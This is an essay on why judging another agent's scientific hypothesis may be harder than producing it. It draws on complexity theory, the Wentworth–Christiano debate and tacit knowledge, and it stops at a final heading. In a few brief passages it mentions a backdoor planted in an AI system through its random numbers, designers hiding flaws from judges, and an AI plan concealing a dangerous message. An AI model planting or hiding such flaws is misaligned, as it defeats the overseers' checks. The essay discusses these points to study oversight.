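# Why judging another agent's scientific hypothesis can be harder than producing one

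## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Scientists usually have more ideas than they can test, so they have to judge which ones to test first. Suppose a chemist wants a small molecule that binds to a particular protein. She designs ten compounds and, because making and testing each one takes weeks, ranks them by how likely she thinks they are to work. A computer program then designs ten more for the same protein, and she ranks those as well. She has the same training for both rankings, but she designed the first ten herself, so she knows which structures she rejected and why she kept the rest. She sees only the finished designs for the program's ten.

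The claim is that people learn something about a candidate's quality by designing it, so someone who receives a finished candidate from another person or a machine is worse placed to judge it. A candidate here is a hypothesis, research idea, material, molecule or proof that someone has proposed but nobody has tested or checked. The chemist is the designer of her own ten compounds and an outside judge of the program's ten. Toner-Rodgers (2024) stated the claim outright in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, but MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has no confidence in that preprint's data or research, so the claim needs other evidence to support it.

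### Why the claim is surprising

People usually expect judging a piece of work to be easier than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on machine learning, gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Academic research seems to follow the same pattern. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do research on AI safety, estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours. Four reviewers who spend three hours each judge it in a total of 12 hours, less than one-eightieth of the time it took to write.

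The essay treats the ease of judging as a general principle that also applies to sports, smartphones and employee performance. It concludes that people can leave much of the research to machines and do the judging themselves, which only works if outside judges are good enough.

In the earlier examples, the judge has a quick, easy test. The rules of sudoku settle whether a grid is right, anyone can open the website and click around, and spectators at a football match can read the scoreboard. But the chemist's test takes weeks, which is why she is ranking compounds in the first place. The OpenAI essay leaves open how much easier judging is without feedback from the real world, and whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it if the reviewer may not run it.

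### Generating, evaluating and testing

"Judging" can therefore mean two quite different activities, and it helps to give them separate names.

- **Generating** is producing a candidate, including the choices and rejections made on the way.
- **Evaluating** is estimating a candidate's quality before the decisive test, usually in order to rank or select.
- **Testing** is running the experiment, proof check or trial that settles whether the candidate is good.

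An economic model of drug search by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, shows how evaluation guides testing. In the model, a molecule is a selection from *N* building blocks, each either included or left out, so there are 2 to the power of *N* possible molecules: eight with three blocks, over a billion with thirty. A predictive model, which can be a scientist's theory, intuition or software, gives each molecule a probability of success, *q*. Every test costs *c*, and a success pays 1. The innovator tests molecules in descending order of *q* and stops at the first success or when *q* drops below *c*. If a test costs a twentieth of what a success would pay, no molecule with less than a 5% chance is worth testing. Evaluation sets the order of the tests, and the tests show which molecules work, so an innovator who evaluates poorly spends money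 on tests that fail.

Agrawal and colleagues call the ranking step "hypothesis generation". That makes sense in their model, because the full list of molecules exists from the start and nobody has to come up with one. The claim about designers, however, requires separating generation from evaluation. In practice the two overlap. A chemist evaluates whenever she drops a structure while generating, and her extra knowledge would come from doing this. For comparing her with an outside judge, evaluation starts once the candidate is finished.

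A test settles whether a candidate is good only if a bad one would probably have failed it. The model assumes that a bad molecule never passes, but real experiments can be so lenient that nearly anything does. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that published code and results don't show whether the experiment could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

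### Three meanings of "harder"

People who say that judging is harder than producing may have any of three things in mind.

One sense of "harder" is that judging takes more time or money. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, argues that AI systems now produce hypotheses faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer review can handle them, while verification remains slow, expensive and specific to each field. This may well be right, but it is mostly a claim about testing capacity. It would still hold if the scientists doing the testing had produced every hypothesis themselves, so a testing backlog isn't evidence that people are bad at judging hypotheses they didn't produce.

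"Harder" can also mean **less accurate**. If three of the program's ten compounds work, a perfect judge ranks those three first, while a judge who guesses has a 30% chance of finding a working compound at each position. Plotting the share of good candidates at each position gives a discovery curve, which is steep for a good judge and flat for one who guesses. The hit rate, meaning the share of tested candidates that prove good, depends on both the judge's skill and the quality of the batch. If instead six of the program's compounds work and only two of the chemist's do, she will get more hits from the program's batch even if she orders it at random.

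Twelve hours of reviewing takes little time, but a quick review can still reach the wrong verdict. The OpenAI essay reasonably treats agreement between separate review committees as evidence that reviewers pick up a real signal, but two committees can share the same taste and both be wrong about which papers will hold up.

The last meaning is that the judge is **unable to exclude a hidden flaw**. A judge can rank candidates well on average and still be unable to guarantee that a particular one is sound. The same essay gives an example from AI safety. A programmer can plant a secret weakness in an AI system by controlling only the source of random numbers during its training, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will see nothing wrong in the training code. The essay suggests that rewriting suspicious code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. Excluding hidden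 flaws matters most when a single bad candidate could do serious damage, or when the designer has a motive to deceive. Accuracy matters more to a chemist who only wants one working compound out of ten.

### Three comparisons that are easy to run together

Suppose the chemist ranks her own ten compounds well and the program's ten badly. Both tasks were judging, so the result doesn't show that judging is harder than making. She might rank the program's compounds badly and still need only an afternoon to do it, compared with a year to design her own. The result also doesn't show that people can't judge machine ideas, because the program's compounds were both machine-made and someone else's, and either could explain why she ranked them badly.

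**Making against judging** concerns whether it takes more to produce a good candidate than to recognise one. An experimenter could randomly assign chemists from one pool either to design a compound or to pick one from a pile, with equal hours and the same information about the protein. Each chemist hands in one compound, the laboratory tests them all, and the experimenter compares the two groups' success rates. The result depends on the share of compounds in the pile that work. Picking is trivial if nine in ten work and may be hopeless if only one in a million does. The experimenter therefore has to vary this share, because someone who tested only one could choose it to get either answer.

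The claim is about **judging one's own candidate versus judging another's**. To test it, two chemists of similar skill could each design ten compounds for the same protein, then rank both batches separately. If each chemist ranks her own batch more accurately than the other chemist does, designing the compounds probably taught her something. People tend to favor their own ideas, but favoring all ten compounds equally doesn't change their order, so ranking within a batch avoids this bias unless a chemist favors some of her compounds over others. Having both chemists design for the same protein addresses the worry that the designer has simply spent longer on the problem. Another group of judges could receive the designer's notes along with her compounds, which would show how much of her knowledge she can convey in writing.

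Comparing **human-made with machine-made** candidates requires a chemist who designed none of them. She ranks ten compounds from a colleague and ten from the program, all unlabeled and in the same format. Other judges could see labels, some of them false, to test whether believing that a machine designed a compound changes its ranking. The two batches should also contain the same share of working compounds and a similar spread of quality. If the program's ten were all slight variations on one structure, they would be hard to rank no matter who or what designed them.

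All of these experiments require the laboratory to test every candidate, including those that every judge ranked last. This is expensive, but otherwise nobody would learn which good candidates the judges rejected.

Real studies often give up one kind of evidence to gain another. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) to rate hypotheses that language models had written about the research puzzles in those scientists' own papers. Language models are AI systems trained on text, which can both write and rate hypotheses. Each scientist who took part received five hypotheses. The design is clever because the judges know the problem about as well as anyone alive but didn't write the hypotheses. However, the study collected ratings without experiments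 to test the hypotheses, so it can show what the scientists thought of the hypotheses but not whether the hypotheses were correct.

### What judges are asked to judge

Whether a judge can be wrong at all depends on which quality of a hypothesis they are assessing. Researchers don't agree on which qualities to assess. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), which describes a system for developing hypotheses, lists eight, including importance, falsifiability and the handling of alternative explanations. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) uses two, novelty and "quality", and acknowledges that no single standard exists. Four qualities cover most of what these lists include.

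**Novelty** is whether anyone has already proposed the hypothesis. The scale in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* runs from a hypothesis already published in essentially the same form to a substantive new contribution. A literature search can refute a claim of novelty by finding the earlier paper, but it can't quite confirm one, and how different an idea must be to count as new is a matter of opinion. Studies also define novelty differently. *BioDisco* (2025), which describes another hypothesis-writing system, measures only whether an idea goes beyond the background material given to the system.

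**Feasibility** is whether somebody could make or test the candidate with the methods, money and time available. Trying it is a fairly good check, although a failed attempt may only show that the people who tried lacked skill.

**Validity** is whether the hypothesis is true, or whether the material does what its designer expects. Bao and colleagues asked their scientists to estimate the probability that a hypothesis was true. A proper test settles the question, at least for practical purposes. Agreement with earlier evidence is a weaker substitute. On the "quality" scale just mentioned, hypotheses score low if they conflict with strong prior evidence and higher if other data corroborate them. The scale measures how well supported an idea already looks, so a surprising idea that happens to be true would score badly.

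**Significance** is how much it would matter if the candidate proved good. *BioDisco* defines it as the potential to advance biological understanding or clinical practice. No experiment measures significance. Citations and later use give some indication of it, but only years afterwards, and both also depend on fashion.

If the chemist has an advantage over an outside judge, it should appear mainly in assessing validity and feasibility, because she learned about these while rejecting other structures. Designing a compound probably wouldn't make her a better judge of its novelty, and an outsider who has read more of the literature might easily do better.

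Fields also differ in how much a test can settle. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, another essay on using AI to do safety research, distinguishes three kinds of work: tasks where success means increasing a number, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research, which is evaluated mainly by people thinking about it. In conceptual research there may be no test beyond people's judgment, and an outside judge's mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time.

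### The kinds of evidence available

Mathematical theory can prove that, for some class of problems, checking a solution takes more work than producing one, but it can't establish whether the chemist's problem belongs to that class. We can reason about what a designer learns as she works to predict when her advantage should be large, and when fondness for her own work might cancel it. The disowned materials preprint is useful at most for its method of measuring judgment, since none of its measurements count as evidence.

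Experiments on people come closest to the designs above, because the experimenter can randomly assign who generates and who evaluates. They may be less realistic, though, if the tasks are short and the candidate hypotheses are simple. Field data, such as reviews of real research proposals, involve real stakes, but outcomes exist mainly for funded proposals. Studies that collect ratings of human and machine ideas and then carry out those ideas can compare the ratings with the results. This can show whether judges are wrong more often about the machine ideas.

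Researchers can control tests of language models as judges more tightly than any experiment on people. They can have a model rate thousands of candidates with known answers, swap the labels, and supply or withhold the record of how the model arrived at each one. The results don't automatically carry over to people, because what a model loses without that record may be quite different from what a chemist loses when she hasn't done the designing. Finally, records of automated discovery systems show what happens when machines produce many candidates and somebody has to choose among them under a real budget. These records tend to cover only the candidates chosen for testing, so they can give a hit rate but not the number of good candidates that were never tested.

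## Theory: when checking a solution is harder than producing one

Computer science has an exact counterpart to the expectation that judging is easier than producing. Suppose a host has to seat 100 guests at three large tables, and some pairs of guests refuse to sit together. She can check a proposed seating plan by making sure each of these pairs is separated, and there are at most 4,950 of them. Finding a plan may be much harder. There are 3 to the power of 100 ways to assign the guests to tables, a 48-digit number, and nobody knows a method that stays fast on every guest list as the lists get longer.

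Computer scientists classify problems like this by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. The class **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class **NP** contains those for which every correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check within such a limit. "Is there a peaceful seating plan?" is in NP because a plan without clashes proves the answer is yes. The plan is called a witness, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check.

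Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check a claimed answer by solving the problem again. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check, but nobody has proved it. Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gives this belief as his first example in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation.

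The definition of NP guarantees a witness only when the answer is "yes". If every possible seating plan puts two enemies at the same table, the host may have no short way to prove this to a guest who suspects the host didn't look hard enough.

### Problems chosen for being easy to check

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from P and NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Intuition from those problems supports only the claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

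His counterexample concerns computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that just prints "hello" halts. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Running the program doesn't always settle the question, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

Several commenters objected that this compares writing one easy program with finding a method for checking all programs. The program that prints "hello" is as easy to check as to write, since a program without loops or calls to itself has to stop. To support Wentworth's point, an example needs a single candidate that is easy to produce and hard to check. One commenter offered semiprimes, which are products of two prime numbers.

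Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 takes a few seconds. Someone who sees only 10,403 and has to say whether it is a semiprime must look for factors. If she tries the primes in order, she will fail 25 times before she reaches 101. If the person who chose the factors gives them to her, she needs only one multiplication to confirm the product and eight small divisions to confirm that both factors are prime, because neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

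The difference is small for a five-digit number. With primes of several hundred digits each, a computer can still multiply them and confirm that they are prime very quickly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. The designer has the witness because she picked the factors before multiplying them, not because she is better at arithmetic than the judge, who has only the product.

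This is consistent with the standard view of P and NP, because semiprimes have a witness and so belong to NP. As another commenter noticed, "generate" has two meanings here. In the seating problem it means solving a problem that someone else has set, while in the semiprime example it means making up a problem whose solution you already know. If a stranger gave the designer a 600-digit number to factor, she would find it as hard as anyone else would. A chemist looking for a compound that binds to a particular protein is in between, because she can't choose the protein but can choose which of the many possible compounds to propose.

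### Retracing the designer's steps

A judge who knows how the designer works can sometimes manage without the witness. If she knows that this designer likes to multiply neighboring primes, she can start near the square root of 10,403. Since 102 squared is 10,404, one more than the number, the factors must be 102 − 1 and 102 + 1, and she has found them in one step instead of 26.

A comment under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* turns this into a general argument. If a simple procedure produces the candidates, a judge who knows the procedure can run it herself and see whether the candidate turns up. The argument fails when the procedure includes random choices. If the designer used *N* random bits, the judge may have to try 2 to the power of *N* possibilities, which is over a trillion when *N* is 40. Forty unrecorded yes-or-no decisions by a chemist, even if none were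 random, could leave an outsider with just as many possibilities to try.

Another commenter asked how someone who writes a halting program knows that it halts. She may be able to prove it, in which case the proof is part of her solution and she should hand it over. Or she may have followed a process that she trusts to produce only halting programs, and then the history of that process is part of the solution. A judge who receives only the program has to reconstruct that history as well as check the program. The commenter thought this view was useless for P and NP but possibly useful elsewhere. It describes ordinary research well, because a finished hypothesis usually arrives without a record of what its designer tried and dropped.

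Some commenters concluded that Wentworth had misused the word "verify". In complexity theory, verifying means checking a supplied proof, and the designer of the halting program supplied none. If the designer does supply a proof but it is too hard to follow, the judge can reject both the program and the proof and ask for a pair that the judge can check. Judging stays easy under this definition because the designer has to do the extra work. The definition is right for mathematics, but it only helps if the designer has a proof to give.

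### Sending candidates back

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects people to be able to delegate a lot of research to AI, replied to Wentworth that the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard to judge. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but judging one that is 6.0000001 inches tall requires very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". You can ask for a taller pile instead of solving that problem. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that halts only if the axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, you can tell the programmer to try again.

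Engineers already do something similar. A commenter pointed out that some websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it's hard to verify that a piece of it is harmless. They offer a simpler format instead, in which visitors can't easily write anything dangerous.

Wentworth answered that judging is difficult because the judge has to rule out problems for all inputs. To know whether software is secure, a judge has to consider every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Borderline cases cause trouble, but an adversary causes more. Sending back obscure candidates doesn't help much against a designer who wants to deceive the judge, because the designer will look for bad candidates that seem perfectly clear, and the judge will accept those without hesitation.

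This answer matters even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a program writes a thousand hypotheses and shows a scientist the ten that score highest on a model of what scientists find convincing. Some will score highly because they are good, and others because they exploit a weakness in scientists' judgment. The second kind will be more common among the ten than among the thousand. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* accepts that optimizing any proxy for research quality too hard can produce work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, although Leike expects such proxies to remain useful for a while.

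A scientist who sends back every hypothesis she can't easily follow may also lose unfamiliar ones, some of which could be the most valuable. The sand example doesn't have this drawback, because a twelve-inch pile is just as good as a six-inch one, so the person asking loses nothing by insisting on twelve inches.

### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

Christiano conceded that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he argued that someone else, possibly another AI system, can look for weaknesses, so the judge only has to confirm the ones reported. Finding a security hole can take months, but confirming a correct report is usually quick. He challenged Wentworth to produce a weakness that remained really hard to confirm after somebody had pointed it out.

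Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of known examples proves little. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code, and took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell which lawyer has correctly identified the other's mistake. Christiano thought the question was easier to investigate than Wentworth implied. Researchers could look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, and could work in fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if a judge can't follow an argument that some software is vulnerable, the person making the argument can prove it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at some entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly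 quickly once someone pointed it out.

Christiano's evidence is better here, although a few contest entries are limited evidence. Juries are a poor comparison because, as a commenter noted, jurors may misunderstand the instructions or ignore them, and neither failure shows that they couldn't follow the lawyers' arguments.

Leike (2023) turned the same idea into a plan in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers. He described a ladder of tasks. People can evaluate the tasks on the bottom rung unaided. On the next rung, they need help from an AI assistant, but the assistant's own work, such as reporting a possible bug, is simple enough for them to check. He hoped to obtain at least all the alignment research that is free of any flaw people could confirm once it was pointed out.

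He also had some experimental evidence. He and his colleagues asked people to assess summaries of texts, and *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* reports that people found 50% more flaws when they were given criticisms written by a language model. He acknowledged that the task wasn't hard for people in the first place. Some of the summaries contained flaws that people had planted, and he said those may have been easier to find than natural ones.

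The remaining problem is what to conclude when the assistant finds no flaws. One commenter described a loop in which the AI reports a problem, people fix it, and they ask again, without ever learning that no problems remain. This is the asymmetry of NP again, since a flaw is a witness that the candidate is bad, but the absence of flaws often has no short witness. Another commenter made the same point about an AI system's plan that might conceal a dangerous message. Even if the plan contains no such message, showing it to someone doesn't make that easy to confirm.

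### Whether everyday delegation settles it

Christiano's broadest argument was that people delegate successfully all the time. They review papers with less effort than it takes to write them, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and users can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth replied that these judgments look easy because we tolerate mistakes. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if the penalty for missing a problem were death. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper either if authors faced the same penalty for including an error.

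The reply is fair, because the two tasks can be compared only if they're held to the same standard. It also shows that Wentworth and Christiano were partly discussing different questions. Wentworth was asking whether a judge can exclude every hidden flaw. Christiano was asking whether judging is accurate enough to be useful, and he said that delegation requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud.

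Wentworth later described the ease of verification as his main disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says he believes that in-depth research into almost any item in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or flip-flops, would reveal defects that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He thinks these defects persist because buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. One reader, however, said that looking into popular products had mostly revealed clever features he hadn't noticed. A buyer can also choose sensibly between two refrigerators in an hour, even if a month of research would reveal faults in both. Wentworth agreed that his view was testable but said that the necessary investigations would be very costly. Until someone does them, household goods don't provide much evidence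 for either side.

A commenter in the same discussion made a simpler argument, that a designer can stay within the part of a field she understands well, while a judge has to deal with whatever candidates arrive. For example, writing your own code is often easier than validating someone else's, which may use techniques you have never seen. The argument holds even without an adversary or a hidden proof, so it also applies to honest colleagues of equal ability.

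### Evaluating research

Leike thinks evaluation is easier than generation for academic research, including alignment research, but he doesn't claim this holds everywhere. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also mentions nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim. Poor products flood the market because customers can't detect this without expensive laboratory equipment. Supplements are much more like the chemist's compounds than smartphones or football matches are, because a person can't tell what a compound does by looking at it.

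For research, he relies mainly on an experiment at NeurIPS in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. They agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for talks or special mention. The 77% figure is less impressive than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly because both would reject most papers.

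Leike has another argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. If evaluating alignment research were never easier than producing it, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it independently. The same reasoning applies to science in general, since scientists build on each other's results and so must be able to judge them to some degree.

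Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the physics or consider who wrote it and how, and most people do both. Scientists often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so people would have to rely more on evaluating the output itself. That would make AI-produced research harder to judge even if it were no worse than human research.

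Carlsmith expects evaluation to work best where researchers can run experiments or use formal methods such as mathematical proof. He attributes the strong record of physics and biology to these methods and notes that progress is harder in fields that lack them. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. He thinks much empirical research on AI systems should be relatively easy to evaluate, because researchers can inspect and alter the systems directly and repeat experiments at computer speed.

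He is more worried about conceptual research, which he defines as research that lacks experimental or formal checks, however abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was highly conceptual, but it falls outside this definition because it made predictions that others could test. Formal methods have limits too, because a proof that a theorem follows from its definitions doesn't establish that the definitions capture what people meant.

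Carlsmith's account is persuasive, but much of what he counts as evaluation is testing. Physicists agree about relativity because they tested its predictions. Their agreement is little evidence of how well they could have ranked the theory against its rivals before those tests. Scientists need to make such rankings when they have more hypotheses than they have time to test.

### What carries over to scientific hypotheses

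The theory applies most directly to mathematics. A mathematician can supply a complete proof with her theorem, and if she writes it in a formal language, a computer can check it, as some automated discovery systems already require. A conjecture without a proof has no such witness, and neither do most hypotheses in the empirical sciences. For example, a chemist can't attach a short proof to a new compound showing that it will bind to a protein, and has to run an experiment to find out whether it does.

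The P and NP argument doesn't show that evaluating hypotheses is easy. It depends on a quick and decisive check, and scientists evaluate hypotheses when they don't have one. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gave the example of a paper claiming that a protein called FoxO controls inflammation during a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for invented data or suspicious statistics, but one paper doesn't contain enough information for her to judge reliably whether the result is correct. More computing power wouldn't supply the missing information.

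The semiprime example only partly fits the chemist's case. It shows how a designer can know something that is hard to see in her finished product, and how sharing that knowledge can make judging easy again. But the person who multiplied 101 by 103 knows for certain that 10,403 is a semiprime, while the chemist only has reasons, possibly bad ones, to think her compound will work. If she learned nothing reliable while designing it, she has no knowledge to share, and the outside judge is at no disadvantage.

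Christiano's point about flaws holds for some defects of a hypothesis. A judge can quickly confirm a problem if someone shows her an earlier paper with the same idea or a published result that contradicts it. But the point doesn't hold for a compound that looks sensible and fails to bind, since only the experiment can reveal that. Critics can therefore help a judge discard bad hypotheses, but they can't tell her which of the remaining ones are true.

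The argument about staying in familiar territory applies almost unchanged to hypotheses, and it complicates the claim about designers. A chemist may judge her own compounds well because she chose a family of structures she already understood. She and a colleague would then each rank their own batch more accurately than the other could, even if neither had learned anything by designing. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by assigning both chemists the same family of structures, equally familiar to each. If each still ranked their own compounds more accurately, familiarity with the structures could not explain the difference.

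## Theory: what a designer learns that a later judge does not

Suppose the chemist spent three weeks on one of her ten compounds. She sketched forty variants, ran each through a program that scores how well a molecule should fit the protein, and kept the one with the best score. A colleague receives the structure and its score and has to decide whether the compound is worth testing. The chemist's design knowledge is what she learned about the compound's quality during those weeks and doesn't automatically pass on.

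Some of what the chemist learns concerns the variants she dropped. Suppose the program passes 5% of useless compounds and its errors are independent. If she tries forty useless compounds, the chance that at least one passes is 87%, compared with 5% if she tries only one. Her colleague sees a single passing compound either way, but should be much less impressed by it after hearing about the other thirty-nine. The chemist also knows why she dropped each variant. If she rejected several close relatives because she expected them to dissolve poorly, this compound may have the same problem.

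The designer also made assumptions, for example that the protein has the same shape in a living cell as in the crystal used to determine its structure. She knows which step of her reasoning is weakest. Perhaps the whole fit depends on one hydrogen bond that she isn't sure will form, though the drawing shows it like any other bond. She also chose which sources to trust. Two laboratories may have published conflicting measurements of similar molecules, and she relied on the one whose methods she knew. Much of this counts against the compound, so a designer's advantage may lie largely in knowing why her own work could fail.

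### What authors leave out

Researchers publish little of this. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, use the term "storytelling tax" for what is lost when authors turn a branching search into a straight story and drop the failed experiments and rejected hypotheses. To estimate this loss, they analyzed 24,008 runs of AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent, and an agent without a record of earlier failures has to find the same dead ends again. The spending figure does not measure how much anyone could have learned from those failures.

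Authors also leave out details of the work that succeeded. Liu and colleagues examined 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 papers from a machine-learning conference, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Most of the missing details, such as the settings for a training run, would be easy to write down. Authors write enough to convince reviewers, who rarely have to rerun the work.

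### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Even a designer who wanted to write everything down might be unable to. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, argued that people know a great deal that they can't tell, which he called tacit knowledge. A cyclist knows how to keep his balance but may not know how he does it, or may be wrong about it. He must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of his speed divided by the angle at which he is tipping, but learning this formula doesn't help anyone ride. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and no description replaces that practice.

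Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness of what we attend to, such as a face, from subsidiary awareness of the clues we rely on to recognize it. In an earlier paper, he wrote that we can say what we attend to focally but are unsure, or entirely ignorant, of what we know only by relying on it. He believed scientists make discoveries the same way, by combining clues they can't fully list into a pattern.

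Polanyi supported this with an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but couldn't say which syllables they were. A chemist could plausibly pick up a sense of which structures fail in the same way. But the people in the experiment learned something true because real shocks followed the syllables. While the chemist is designing, nobody has tested the compound yet, so her feedback comes from a scoring program and her own reasoning. Her hunches can't be much better than that feedback. Polanyi claimed only that intuition is a skill for "scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right".

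Scientists can use most of their tacit knowledge to judge other agents' work as well as to produce their own. A chemist with a trained eye for molecules, for example, can use it on compounds designed by a program as well as on her own. This knowledge explains why experts judge better than novices, but it gives designers an advantage over later judges only if they acquire some of it while working on the particular candidate.

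A related idea in philosophy, maker's knowledge, is that someone who makes a thing knows what it is from her own intentions, while an onlooker has to work it out from the result. In Polanyi's example, an onlooker could know the physics and chemistry of a watch's parts without knowing that they are there to tell the time, and so not understand the watch. The chemist knows that she added one group of atoms to grip the protein and another to help the compound dissolve, so she knows what to check. But her intentions don't make the compound bind, so she can't tell from them whether the design works.

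An outsider can recover some tacit knowledge by going through the same steps. Polanyi observed that chess players come to understand a master's thinking by replaying his games, and that a novice learns a craft by trying to combine a master's movements as the master does. Chess players can do this because they have a record of every move, whereas the chemist's colleague sees only the finished hypothesis.

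### The cost of rebuilding an argument

Even reasoning that the designer could state clearly often reaches the reader in a form that is hard to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, compares an author's argument to a graph whose points are claims, evidence and assumptions and whose lines show which supports which. To write a paper, the author has to put this graph into a reading order. She leaves out assumptions that would be tedious to list, signals connections with words like "therefore", and admits a limitation without saying which claims it weakens. A reader who wants to check the argument has to rebuild the graph first.

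The author works out the structure once, but every reader has to rebuild it. If forty readers each need five hours, they spend 200 hours in total. If the author spent 20 hours recording the structure, and this cut each reader's time to two hours, the readers would save 120 hours. She has little reason to do this, because it saves her readers' time rather than her own.

Ma thinks science could tolerate this while writing a plausible paper took expertise and months of work, which discouraged people who weren't serious. AI systems have made plausible papers easy to write without making them comparably easy to check, so the effort of writing no longer filters out as much. The same would apply to hypotheses. A chemist who needs three weeks for each compound has a good reason to abandon weak ones early, so her colleague receives only the ones she kept. A program that designs a thousand compounds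 in an afternoon saves no design work by dropping the weak ones, so it may leave that selection to the judge.

As Ma says, the filter was always rough because it selected for effort, and people put a lot of effort into wrong ideas. He also doubts that better AI will restore the balance, partly because a better generator lets one person produce many papers at once, while someone still has to verify each paper separately. This argument is more convincing for checks that need a laboratory than for checks a computer can do, since a good checking program could process a thousand papers in parallel.

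### Blueprints

Ma's remedy is for authors to publish the network alongside the paper as a "**blueprint**". Each point has a type, such as claim, evidence, assumption or question, and a status, which for evidence can be missing, cited or verified. Lines between points mark relations such as "supports" and "contradicts". The chemist could enter "this compound binds to the protein" as a claim, supported by her program's score and by the assumption about the protein's shape. Her colleague could attach a risk to the claim, such as the doubtful hydrogen bond, and the chemist would have to answer it or lower the claim's status. Software flags circular arguments and claims marked as supported without any support.

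He took the idea from mathematicians who use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They break a long proof into a network of small statements that different people can work on separately. Terence Tao and his collaborators organized the checking of a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture this way, and people who didn't understand the whole proof could contribute pieces. The computer checks whether each piece is correct in Lean, while a statement in chemistry is marked "supported" only on its author's word.

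Ma acknowledges other limits. An author can hide the difficult part of an argument inside one large, vague entry, and no automatic warning can detect whether she has divided the argument well. Someone who can generate a plausible paper can also generate a plausible blueprint, though a reviewer may find it easier to challenge the individual links. Interpretive research may not fit the format at all. Ma has built a working prototype, but nobody has yet shown that it saves reviewers time or helps them find more errors.

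Blueprints also address a narrower problem than the chemist's. Ma uses "validity" to mean whether the evidence and reasoning support a claim, and a well-supported claim about a compound can still be false. Blueprints would help her pass on her assumptions, her sources and her doubts about particular steps. But the standard set of types has no entry for a variant she tried and dropped, although users can add their own types.

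Liu and colleagues propose that researchers publish a package of claims, code, data and a branching record of the project, in which each dead end has its own entry stating what the researchers tried, how it failed and what they learned. AI agents that received such packages reproduced 64.4% of results, compared with 57.4% for agents that had the usual paper and code. The packages also contain clearer instructions, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the record of failures. On five open-ended tasks, that record helped agents make progress faster but sometimes kept capable ones from trying anything outside the earlier attempts. An outside judge who reads all of a designer's reasons could similarly start to see the candidate as the designer does and lose the independence that made her useful.

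### How better estimates save tests

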